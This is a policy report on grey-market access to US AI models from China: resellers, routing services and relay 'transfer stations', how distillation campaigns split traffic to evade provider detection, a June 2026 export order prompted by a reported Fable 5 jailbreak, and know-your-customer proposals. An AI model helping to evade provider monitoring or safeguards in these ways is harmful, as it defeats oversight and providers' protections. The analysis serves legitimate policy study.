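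Anthropic refuses commercial service to companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, among other countries, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. OpenAI blocks its API in China and warns that anyone who uses or resells access from an unsupported country may lose their account, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers. Google doesn't offer its Gemini API in China either.

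Until September 2025, these limits were mostly based on location, which left gaps. Zilan Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (June 2025) describes two. Microsoft's Azure cloud still served Chinese business customers from data centres outside China, and Anthropic accepted Chinese companies' subsidiaries in supported countries.

Anthropic closed the second gap with an ownership rule, announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The rule excludes any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country, wherever it operates. That includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these businesses to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude for military work or distil it. The rule could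 affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder.

The 50% test is hard to apply in some cases. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a start-up, multiplying the two stakes gives 36%, but the Chinese company still controls the start-up through the holding company. Anthropic's wording about control would probably cover this start-up. It is less clear whether the rule covers a start-up whose majority owner is a Chinese citizen, since the test counts shares that companies hold. In either case, Anthropic first has to find out who the owners are.

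The rules barring Chinese users from tools like Claude and ChatGPT are the companies' own. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) states that the US government bars these users, but Washington has largely left the decision to the providers, apart from a short intervention over two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### What there is to see

CNAS sorts the evidence of a distillation campaign into four kinds of signal. Content is what the customer asks for and what the model returns. Identity covers the account, the API key and the means of payment. Network origin is where on the internet the requests come from. Behaviour over time includes the volume of requests, templates that recur across accounts, and sudden moves to a new model.

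Suppose a Chinese developer wants 100,000 worked solutions to programming problems. A single request looks like any programmer's. The account may belong to a small company in Delaware, and the network address to a data centre in Singapore. But the same template arriving 100,000 times gives the developer away, so the developer has good reason to split the work up.

The table shows who can see each signal on each route, where "host" means the company whose computers run the model.

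| Route | Content | Identity | Network origin | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer, as the customer states it | Developer | Developer, on its own service |
| Cloud company | Cloud company; developer sees little or nothing | Cloud company, as the customer states it | Cloud company | Cloud company, on its own service |
| Commercial routing service | Host and routing service | Routing service | Routing service | Routing service; each host sees a fragment |
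| Routing software the user runs | Host | Host, as the customer states it | Host, unless the user hides it | Only the user sees all of it |
| Transfer station | Host and usually the station | The station at most | The station at most | The station at most; the host sees it mixed with other customers' traffic |

### Through the developer or a cloud company

A developer that serves its own model can see all four signals and has a strong reason to look, because helping a competitor would cost it more than the competitor pays in fees. But it sees only its own service. If the developer in the example splits its requests equally among OpenAI, Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS), each provider sees about 33,000. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies deliberately spread their operations this way and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

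Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models. A request to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to AWS, so AWS can see the four signals and Anthropic may see none of them. AWS has less reason than Anthropic to look for them, because it earns money from whichever models its customers want, and the big clouds also offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. CNAS adds that the relevant staff at a cloud company may be split between security and sales teams, and that contracts can leave unclear whether the cloud company or the developer is responsible for stopping a campaign.

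Privacy promises also make detection harder. AWS guarantees that it does not share customers' inputs and outputs with model providers, and a bank or a hospital might not use Claude without that guarantee. Some customers also have "zero data retention" agreements, under which nobody keeps the text after the model answers. A campaign that shows up only as a pattern across thousands of requests is then very hard to find, because there is no stored text to search.

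Anthropic changed part of this a week after CNAS published. From 9 June 2026, it required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform, including the three big clouds, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. It said some attacks only become visible across multiple requests. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored text stays in the cloud environment. The rule covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but didn't change the terms for other Claude models, so someone willing to distill Claude Opus instead could still use a cloud account with zero retention.

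By November Anthropic was offering business customers a way around its own rule. Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) describes a system that looks for sophisticated misuse without Anthropic or the cloud company retaining the customer's data. The security chief at Wells Fargo, one of the customers that helped design it, says the bank holds the logs under its own encryption keys while Anthropic runs the detection. This seems a reasonable compromise for a bank, which is unlikely to distill Anthropic's models. Whether the system would detect a campaign spread over many accounts depends on how well Anthropic can compare logs held by different customers.

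The host may soon be even further removed from the developer. Amazon announced on 2 December, in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), that customers can run Claude in their own data centres on AWS equipment.

### Through a routing service or the user's own software

A commercial routing service such as OpenRouter gives programmers one connection to many companies' models. It sends each request to whichever model is cheapest or best for the task, and switches if a provider has an outage. Thousands of ordinary businesses use such services for convenience. But the service can present its own credentials and network address to the company hosting the model, so a request from Shenzhen looks like any other OpenRouter request. It also splits one customer's requests among several hosts.

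The routing service therefore holds the records that link a customer to its requests. It has no duty to share them, and it earns more when it handles more requests. OpenRouter lets customers restrict themselves to models whose makers permit distillation, but the setting is optional, and a company set on unauthorised distillation won't turn it on.

CNAS says that routing services have no formal relationships with developers that would push them to act, but Qian (2026) says they work under transparent enterprise agreements and charge standard rates. Either way, the routing service OpenRouter would have much less to sell without Claude and GPT, so their developers could probably insist on some checks.

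A company can also run free routing software, such as LiteLLM, on its own machines. This makes it easy to divide a campaign among several providers, so that no outside party has a record of the whole. The software alone does not hide the customer's identity or network origin from the host. Banning it would achieve little because anyone can install another copy, and most people use it for legitimate reasons.

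### Through a transfer station

Transfer stations are technically similar, but they exist to get round the providers' limits. The customer pays in yuan, often through WeChat or Alipay. The station forwards the request from a server abroad under its own account, then passes the answer back. The host sees the request's content and the station's account and address. The station handles many customers' translations, essays and bug fixes at once, so the host also struggles to pick out any one customer's behaviour.

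A station that forwards requests can read them and knows who paid, while one that only sells account credentials may know very little. No station gains by reporting a customer. According to CNAS, CloseAI, a large operator, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses, so it already budgets for the accounts it expects to lose.

Qian describes a market in which few people run the whole chain. Some supply accounts, others operate the stations, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale and sell it on. When a provider bans an operator, the suppliers and customers remain, and a replacement can open within hours.

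Some of the accounts used to get access belong to other customers. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that used stolen credentials to resell access to OpenAI's models on Azure. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. In a case like that, the host sees the identity of the innocent customer whose credentials were stolen.

### How large is the resale market?

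The most cited figure is for a shop on Taobao, China's biggest e-commerce platform, that had sold access to Claude more than 50,000 times, including 7,000 repeat purchases. CNAS repeated the figure in 2026, but it comes from Qian's June 2025 article and is probably well out of date. More recently, one occupant of an office building in Beijing's university district told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were reselling access to US models.

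The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) describes the larger operators. CloseAI names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and advertises its service for distillation, among other uses. BianXie AI claims over 20,000 customers. Chatfire says it supplies more than 70 smaller resellers and handles over $1 million of API usage a day. These claims come from the operators' own websites, and resellers have a reason to look big. But if Chatfire's figure is right, a distillation campaign could easily hide in traffic of that size. At Claude Opus 4.6's output price, $1 million buys 40 billion tokens, so the tokens implied by MiniMax's exchanges would equal three to eight days of such traffic.

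The committee also found that these operators' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, state-owned carriers that lost their US operating authority in 2021 and 2022. It concluded that entities answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt and answer. That overstates what the carriers can see, because ordinary encryption would hide the text from them, though not the volume or destination of the traffic. State-owned companies also carry nearly all internet traffic in and out of mainland China, so we can learn little about an operator from its use of them. The stations are the greater risk, because many of them can read the text and Chinese law can compel those in China to hand it over.

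*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports the best measurement of the servers themselves, made by the security company Team Cymru. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. Some Chinese developers run a relay just for themselves, so the number of servers is not the number of businesses. The first 10,867 were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them.

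CNAS scanned for two common reselling programs and found a concentration in Hong Kong and Singapore. That is compatible with the spread across hosting companies, because one city can have many of them. But Team Cymru also found a cluster of more than 300 relays in the United States. Pressure on Hong Kong and Singapore might disrupt much of the trade for a while, but the operators could rent servers elsewhere.

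Seventeen relays in that American cluster sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 GB and downloading 1.4 GB. Team Cymru thought the large uploads could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests. The 58-to-1 ratio of uploads to downloads would suit coding agents, which keep resending the conversation so far, or a developer submitting its own model's work for Claude to grade. It seems a poor fit for collecting long answers.

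### Most customers just want to use the model

Nearly everyone who has studied the market describes the demand as ordinary. Many of the reviewers at the Taobao shop were computing students. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. *Real Money, Fake Models* points out that researchers in China publish heavily at the main AI conferences, and that work on frontier models is hard to do without access to them. Price also matters, since transfer stations commonly charge 10 to 30% of the official rate, using shared subscriptions, resold quotas and in some cases stolen cards.

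Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found that payments to these services from suspected Chinese wallets rise in the days after a US model launch. It says it can't confirm the cause. Programmers keen to try the new model would produce the same rise as distillers.

Lawfare calls the distillation campaigns "just an offshoot" of this grey market. That is probably true by number of customers, but nobody has published a breakdown by volume, and a few distillers could account for a large share of the tokens. Ordinary customers also pay for the servers and accounts that distillers use, and their traffic hides the distillers.

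Transfer stations may also be supplying training data. On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some of them secretly keep users' data and sell it to model makers for training, according to the China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) article *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). A month earlier Qian had reported the same claim from Chinese developers but called it unverified. The ministry was warning users about their privacy and had no obvious motive to help Washington's case, so its statement is fairly good evidence that the practice exists, but it doesn't show how common the practice is.

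A developer that buys these logs doesn't have to query Claude itself. An engineer in Hangzhou asks for help with a real bug, the station saves the exchange, and the developer later buys it along with thousands of others. The request looks innocent to Anthropic because the engineer only wanted help with the bug. The buyer can't choose the questions, though, or be sure which model answered them. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real Gemini 2.5 passed with almost 84%.

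### What this means for policy

A transfer station can replace the customer's name and address, but it has to pass on the text of the request to get an answer. The text is therefore the only signal that reaches the model's host whatever route the request takes. It is most useful for catching requests that few honest customers would send, such as attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and least useful for plain coding questions.

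No single company can count on seeing a whole campaign. Anthropic came fairly close with MiniMax by linking accounts on its own service, but it couldn't see what MiniMax was asking Gemini. A rule that applies only to developers would push distillers towards the clouds and routing services. Many of the records needed to trace a whole campaign belong to American companies, so Congress and US agencies could address the contracts and incentives that keep those records apart. They have much less influence over a transfer station, which someone in China can open for 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (a few hundred dollars), by one operator's estimate in China Newsweek.

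## Is giving a foreigner access to a model an export?

Giving a foreigner access to a model is probably not an export under current US law, though no court has ruled on this. For years the Commerce Department told companies that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export. In June 2026 it took a different view of two Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers worldwide.

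### What export law controls

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US rules for exports with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They apply to physical goods, software and "technology", which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as the drawings for a jet engine. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item's place on that list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

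Sending a machine or a file abroad is an export, but an export can also happen entirely inside the United States. If an engineer in Ohio gives controlled drawings to a Brazilian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, which roughly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The term therefore covers a Canadian on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card.

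BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can also notify a single company, in an is-informed letter, that a specified export needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

### Commerce's position on remote use

In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) said that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the regulations, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS made an exception for providers who know that their service will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

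Two later opinions extended this reasoning. In 2011 BIS said that a foreign employee does not receive a deemed export of customers' files merely by maintaining a cloud provider's servers, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it is not an export of the software, even when foreign governments use encryption products that would have needed a licence if shipped. But BIS added that there "may be export of technology in this context", which matters for AI because a model's answer can contain technical information.

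The opinions answered particular questions, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. The customers it had in mind were running their own programs on rented machines. A Claude customer receives text written by Anthropic's model, so BIS could reasonably have decided that the old answer no longer applied. It had not announced such a change before June 2026. The opinions were still on its website, and companies widely relied on them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

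In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list, under the code 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to send those weights abroad, but not to let customers use the model through an API.

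The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement, often described as the rule's repeal, left it in the regulations. BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In June 2026, then, the regulations contained an unenforced control on weights and no stated control on access.

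### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a general commercial model, and Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected customers. On 12 June it received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. That covered customers abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

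A jailbreak reportedly prompted the export controls. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, giving the government's side. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused.

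Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less alarming jailbreak technique, which, as Anthropic understood it, essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

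The two accounts may partly describe the same evidence. A defender repairing a program and an attacker breaking into it both start by asking where its flaws are. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". That supports Anthropic but doesn't rule out that the same method would also have produced a working attack. If it would have, Sacks had a reasonable case for urgency, though a weaker one if GPT-5.5 could do the same and stayed on sale.

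Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that is-informed letters don't need one. The government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as had Britain, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. Kessler didn't say whether officials had learnt something important in the few days after the launch or had reconsidered a risk they had first accepted.

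Officials worried that a foreign user would get Fable to help with a cyberattack, which is direct use. None of these accounts mentions copying, and officials made their accusation about Moonshot and Fable only in July. Distillation is relevant to this case because lawyers expect the government to cite it when defending its claim that access is an export.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the organisations were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

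In return, according to the letter, Anthropic promised to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" involving the two models. Cooperating on "releases" could mean anything from notifying the government to giving it an effective veto. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, which quotes these terms, notes that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern.

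Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, according to *The Wrong Lever*, an essay by adakonig that criticizes the order. But S&P Global called the outcome a partial reversal in a July report, so Commerce may have kept some conditions.

The order has probably had a lasting effect on other developers. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its release. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next company take part. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS could "limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out. Joining is still formally voluntary, but a company that declines has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

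Members of both parties were uneasy about this way of making policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

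### Does the legal theory hold up?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

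The military-intelligence ground is much narrower than the order. It could support a licence requirement for exports that might reach Chinese intelligence, but the order also applied to people with no apparent connection to it, such as a dentist in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The statute applies the emerging-technology ground to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, but Kessler testified that the order had not been through interagency review.

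Both grounds also require an export, so whether either applies depends largely on what the government thinks Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three possibilities.

| What Commerce would control | Foreigners who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Staff who handle the file, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would not affect them |
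| Dangerous answers | Users who ask for controlled information, such as how to use attack software | The provider has to recognise such answers before sending them |
| All access | Every user | Commerce has long said that remote use is not an export |

The letter took the broadest approach by applying to the models themselves. Mayer Brown says this was the first time Commerce had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly refers to something else. The definition also requires that the information be needed for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter didn't name one.

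Harvard Law Review argues that using Fable is not a release. Under a 2016 BIS rule, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and theoretical or potential access isn't one either, because neither reveals the underlying technology. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code.

Commerce could reply that a user who asks enough questions can distil the model, so access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing the model's answers to object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can laboriously work back from object code to something like the original source code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of extraction should make an AI model's answers a release when it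 doesn't make object code one.

This argument works well for foreign users inside the United States but not for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export. For a user in Paris, Anthropic would have to rely on the fact that it sends no code, which would probably be enough in most cases.

 

Distilling a model also takes a very large number of answers. That might justify treating 13 million exchanges by one company as a transfer of technology, but it does little to justify treating a French lawyer's question about a contract the same way.

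The government's more promising argument is that the model's answers can be exports. Users do receive the answers, and the 2014 opinion left open that remote use could involve an export of technology. If Fable explained to someone in Tehran how to use controlled attack software, the explanation might qualify. But this would justify controlling only those answers. To justify blocking everything, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disagreed about. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The published text doesn't mention individual answers, which makes this argument harder to defend.

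Anthropic might defend itself with an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely, since it says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. But it had given those people only access to the software, which it kept. Anthropic would be arguing that access counts as distribution for the exception but not for the definition of an export. The exception would also hardly cover Mythos 5, which few customers could use.

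Other legal powers also have limits. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the emergency powers law behind them exempts "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. BIS could also use a temporary category on its control list to publish a control for models above a stated technical threshold. Mayer Brown suggests this because it would show every developer which models are controlled, but it would not settle whether access is an export.

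### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had employees in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

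Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. With its access back, the company had little reason to keep paying lawyers. The government therefore never had to defend its theory before a judge, and it can use the theory again.

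### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would give BIS explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. The bill is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres when they are not allowed to buy them.

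The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition applies only if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences and impose penalties, as it does for exports. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but wouldn't need their approval.

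The bill is some evidence that BIS lacked this power in June. If remote access already counted as an export, the House would have had little reason to add it to the law as a separate activity. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) also says that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, which supports the bill, says the bill would "clarify" BIS's authority. IAPS also expects the bill to affect how BIS interprets its power over AI models, although the Senate version has narrower wording meant to exclude low-risk software services.

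The bill is still pending in the Senate, where it went to the Banking Committee. Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden sponsor the Senate version. The advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the bill on 25 June, during the Anthropic dispute (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

BIS has since dealt with part of the chip problem without new legislation. Its rule of 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Because the rule controls the chips, which are certainly items, BIS doesn't have to claim that remote use is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, says the rule narrows the old position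 on remote access without entirely overturning it. The same approach wouldn't work well for Claude, because the servers that run it can stay in the United States.

Passing the bill would give a future order like June's a much firmer legal basis, but it could also burden the companies that distillers target. The House text covers "negligent" as well as deliberate access. If Moonshot reached a controlled model through false accounts, Anthropic might have to show that it had taken enough care to keep Moonshot out.

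### Why a nationality rule became a total ban

To keep Fable running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship and immigration status of every user. A company can estimate where someone is from a payment card and an internet address, but it can't use them to tell an American in Chicago from a German there on a student visa. Business accounts make this harder, because a hospital may have thousands of staff under one contract, and a company like Legion may build Claude into a product whose users Anthropic never deals with. BIS had told cloud providers since 2009 that they didn't need to ask about nationality, so few had reason to build a system for checking it.

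An order limited to the countries in the military-intelligence provision would have been less disruptive. Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, so the narrower order would have changed little for honest customers. Most of the additional burden of the shutdown fell on Americans and citizens of friendly countries. But the shutdown also stopped people who reached Fable through transfer stations, which was an advantage over a narrower order because a provider that can't identify disguised customers can be sure of excluding them only by excluding everyone.

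The damage to American influence is hard to measure, but commentators in friendly countries responded quickly. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, argued two days after the order that India needed AI under its own control. In Europe, Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replied to talk of an American "kill switch" that the order might reflect a real cybersecurity concern and was not a deliberate move against Europe. He may be right about the motive, but a European company that lost its model for more than two weeks has reason to want a backup either way. An open-weight Chinese model is an obvious candidate, because Washington cannot switch off a copy that the company already has.

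Lutnick's second letter was easier to comply with because it approved organisations and let their foreign employees use the model. Anthropic could check a list of names, and each employer already knew who worked for it. The November chip rule similarly depends on where a corporate customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and it applies only above the equivalent of roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre can investigate a few customers of that size, but Anthropic can't do the same for hundreds of millions of users. Any access rule short of a total ban therefore requires checking identities and deciding which customers are important enough to check.

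## What would know-your-customer rules for model access require, and would they work?

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require AI providers to identify each customer, and whoever owns or controls it, before or while serving it. No federal law yet requires this for access to AI models. A well-designed rule would probably make large copying campaigns slower and more expensive, but it would do much less against a hacker who needs only one account.

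### How banks do it

Banks have worked under know-your-customer rules for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of them. A bank must identify each customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It must then assess how risky the customer is, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

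Suppose a company says it imports furniture from Vietnam. The bank checks the company's registration and the owner's passport, and expects a few large payments a month to suppliers. If the account instead takes in hundreds of small cash deposits and sends the money to Cyprus the same day, the bank should file a report, even though every document was genuine.

The banking rules did little until the government enforced them. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums across several days or accounts. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. An AI rule with a published volume threshold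 would encourage customers to split their usage in the same way.

The evidence on money laundering itself is discouraging. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. That figure understates the benefit because it omits criminals whom the rules deterred and convictions that relied on bank records, but nobody has shown that the omitted benefit is large. The cost is easier to measure. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. That is nearly 180 times the 2024 budget of FinCEN, the agency that receives their reports, which was $229 million.

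AI developers have one advantage over banks, which is that they have their own commercial reason to keep distillers out, while a bank earns money from a launderer's deposits. But banks get international help that has no equivalent for AI accounts. An intergovernmental body, the Financial Action Task Force, sets standards that its members write into their own laws, and 166 national intelligence units share information about suspicious money. A launderer whom a New York bank turns away will face similar questions in Frankfurt.

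### From renting computers to using models

Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power. They suggested a threshold of about the computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that the rules would cover only a handful of models. Providers would verify any customer above the threshold, along with its key staff and beneficial owners, and report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs would include an owner in a country of concern, unclear funding, or being on the Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to export restrictions. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could apply the threshold without looking at customers' data.

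Egan and Heim's proposal covers the training of models but not the use of finished ones. Its threshold would not catch distillation. By the upper estimate, the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 used 8 × 10²² operations in total, about 1/250 of the 2 × 10²⁵ or so that outside estimates give for GPT-4's training. A provider could instead set a limit on tokens, which it already counts for billing, but a limit low enough to catch distillers would also catch many ordinary businesses.

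The Commerce Department went further in January 2024 with a proposed rule for US cloud companies, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which had no volume threshold for identity checks. A cloud company would have had to collect every customer's name, address, contact details, internet addresses and source of payment, and verify the identity of foreign customers. For business customers, it would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the business or had "substantial control" of it. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and certify its procedures to Commerce every year. It would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

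The BIS proposal would also have given American resellers the same duties as cloud companies. A cloud company would have had to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't checking its customers.

One weakness was that cloud companies had to verify only foreigners, which gave dishonest foreigners a reason to claim to be American. BIS seems to have seen the problem, since it asked the public whether the information it wanted companies to collect would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans.

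The rule probably would not have applied to ordinary use of Claude or GPT. BIS defined the covered services as those that let customers run software they choose, whereas an API customer sends requests to software the provider runs. But BIS said its definition included proxy services, so the rule would have covered some of the American infrastructure that hides where requests come from.

Industry disliked the proposed rule. Companies had until 29 April 2024 to comment on what Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) calls "significant" duties to check, monitor and report. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told Commerce that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm users' privacy and ultimately national security. Some commenters on an earlier outline in 2021 thought that hackers were savvy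 enough to avoid identity checks.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised it since. The rule's requirement to report AI training was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so his administration could revive that half of the rule without contradicting itself.

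### What the 2026 proposals would require

US policymakers have since turned their attention to the use of models, but the main proposals of 2026 would not create a general duty to check customers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the Commerce Department publish guidance on preventing distillation and open a channel for developers to voluntarily share information with it. IAPS does not include the lack of mandatory customer checks among the four meaningful gaps it identifies in the bill.

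CNAS wants the government's testing centre, CAISI, to work with industry on best practices, which could include guidance on verifying business customers. This would mainly help smaller developers that lack good defences. CNAS is much harsher on foreign routing services, proposing that Commerce put a service on the Entity List if distillers have used it and its customer checks are inadequate. It then wants developers and cloud providers to look closely at any new intermediary that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a listed one, because operators often close and reopen under another name. A routing service in Singapore could therefore face export restrictions partly for lacking checks that an American competitor has no legal duty to make. The restrictions would be easier to defend if Congress first required American services to make the same checks.

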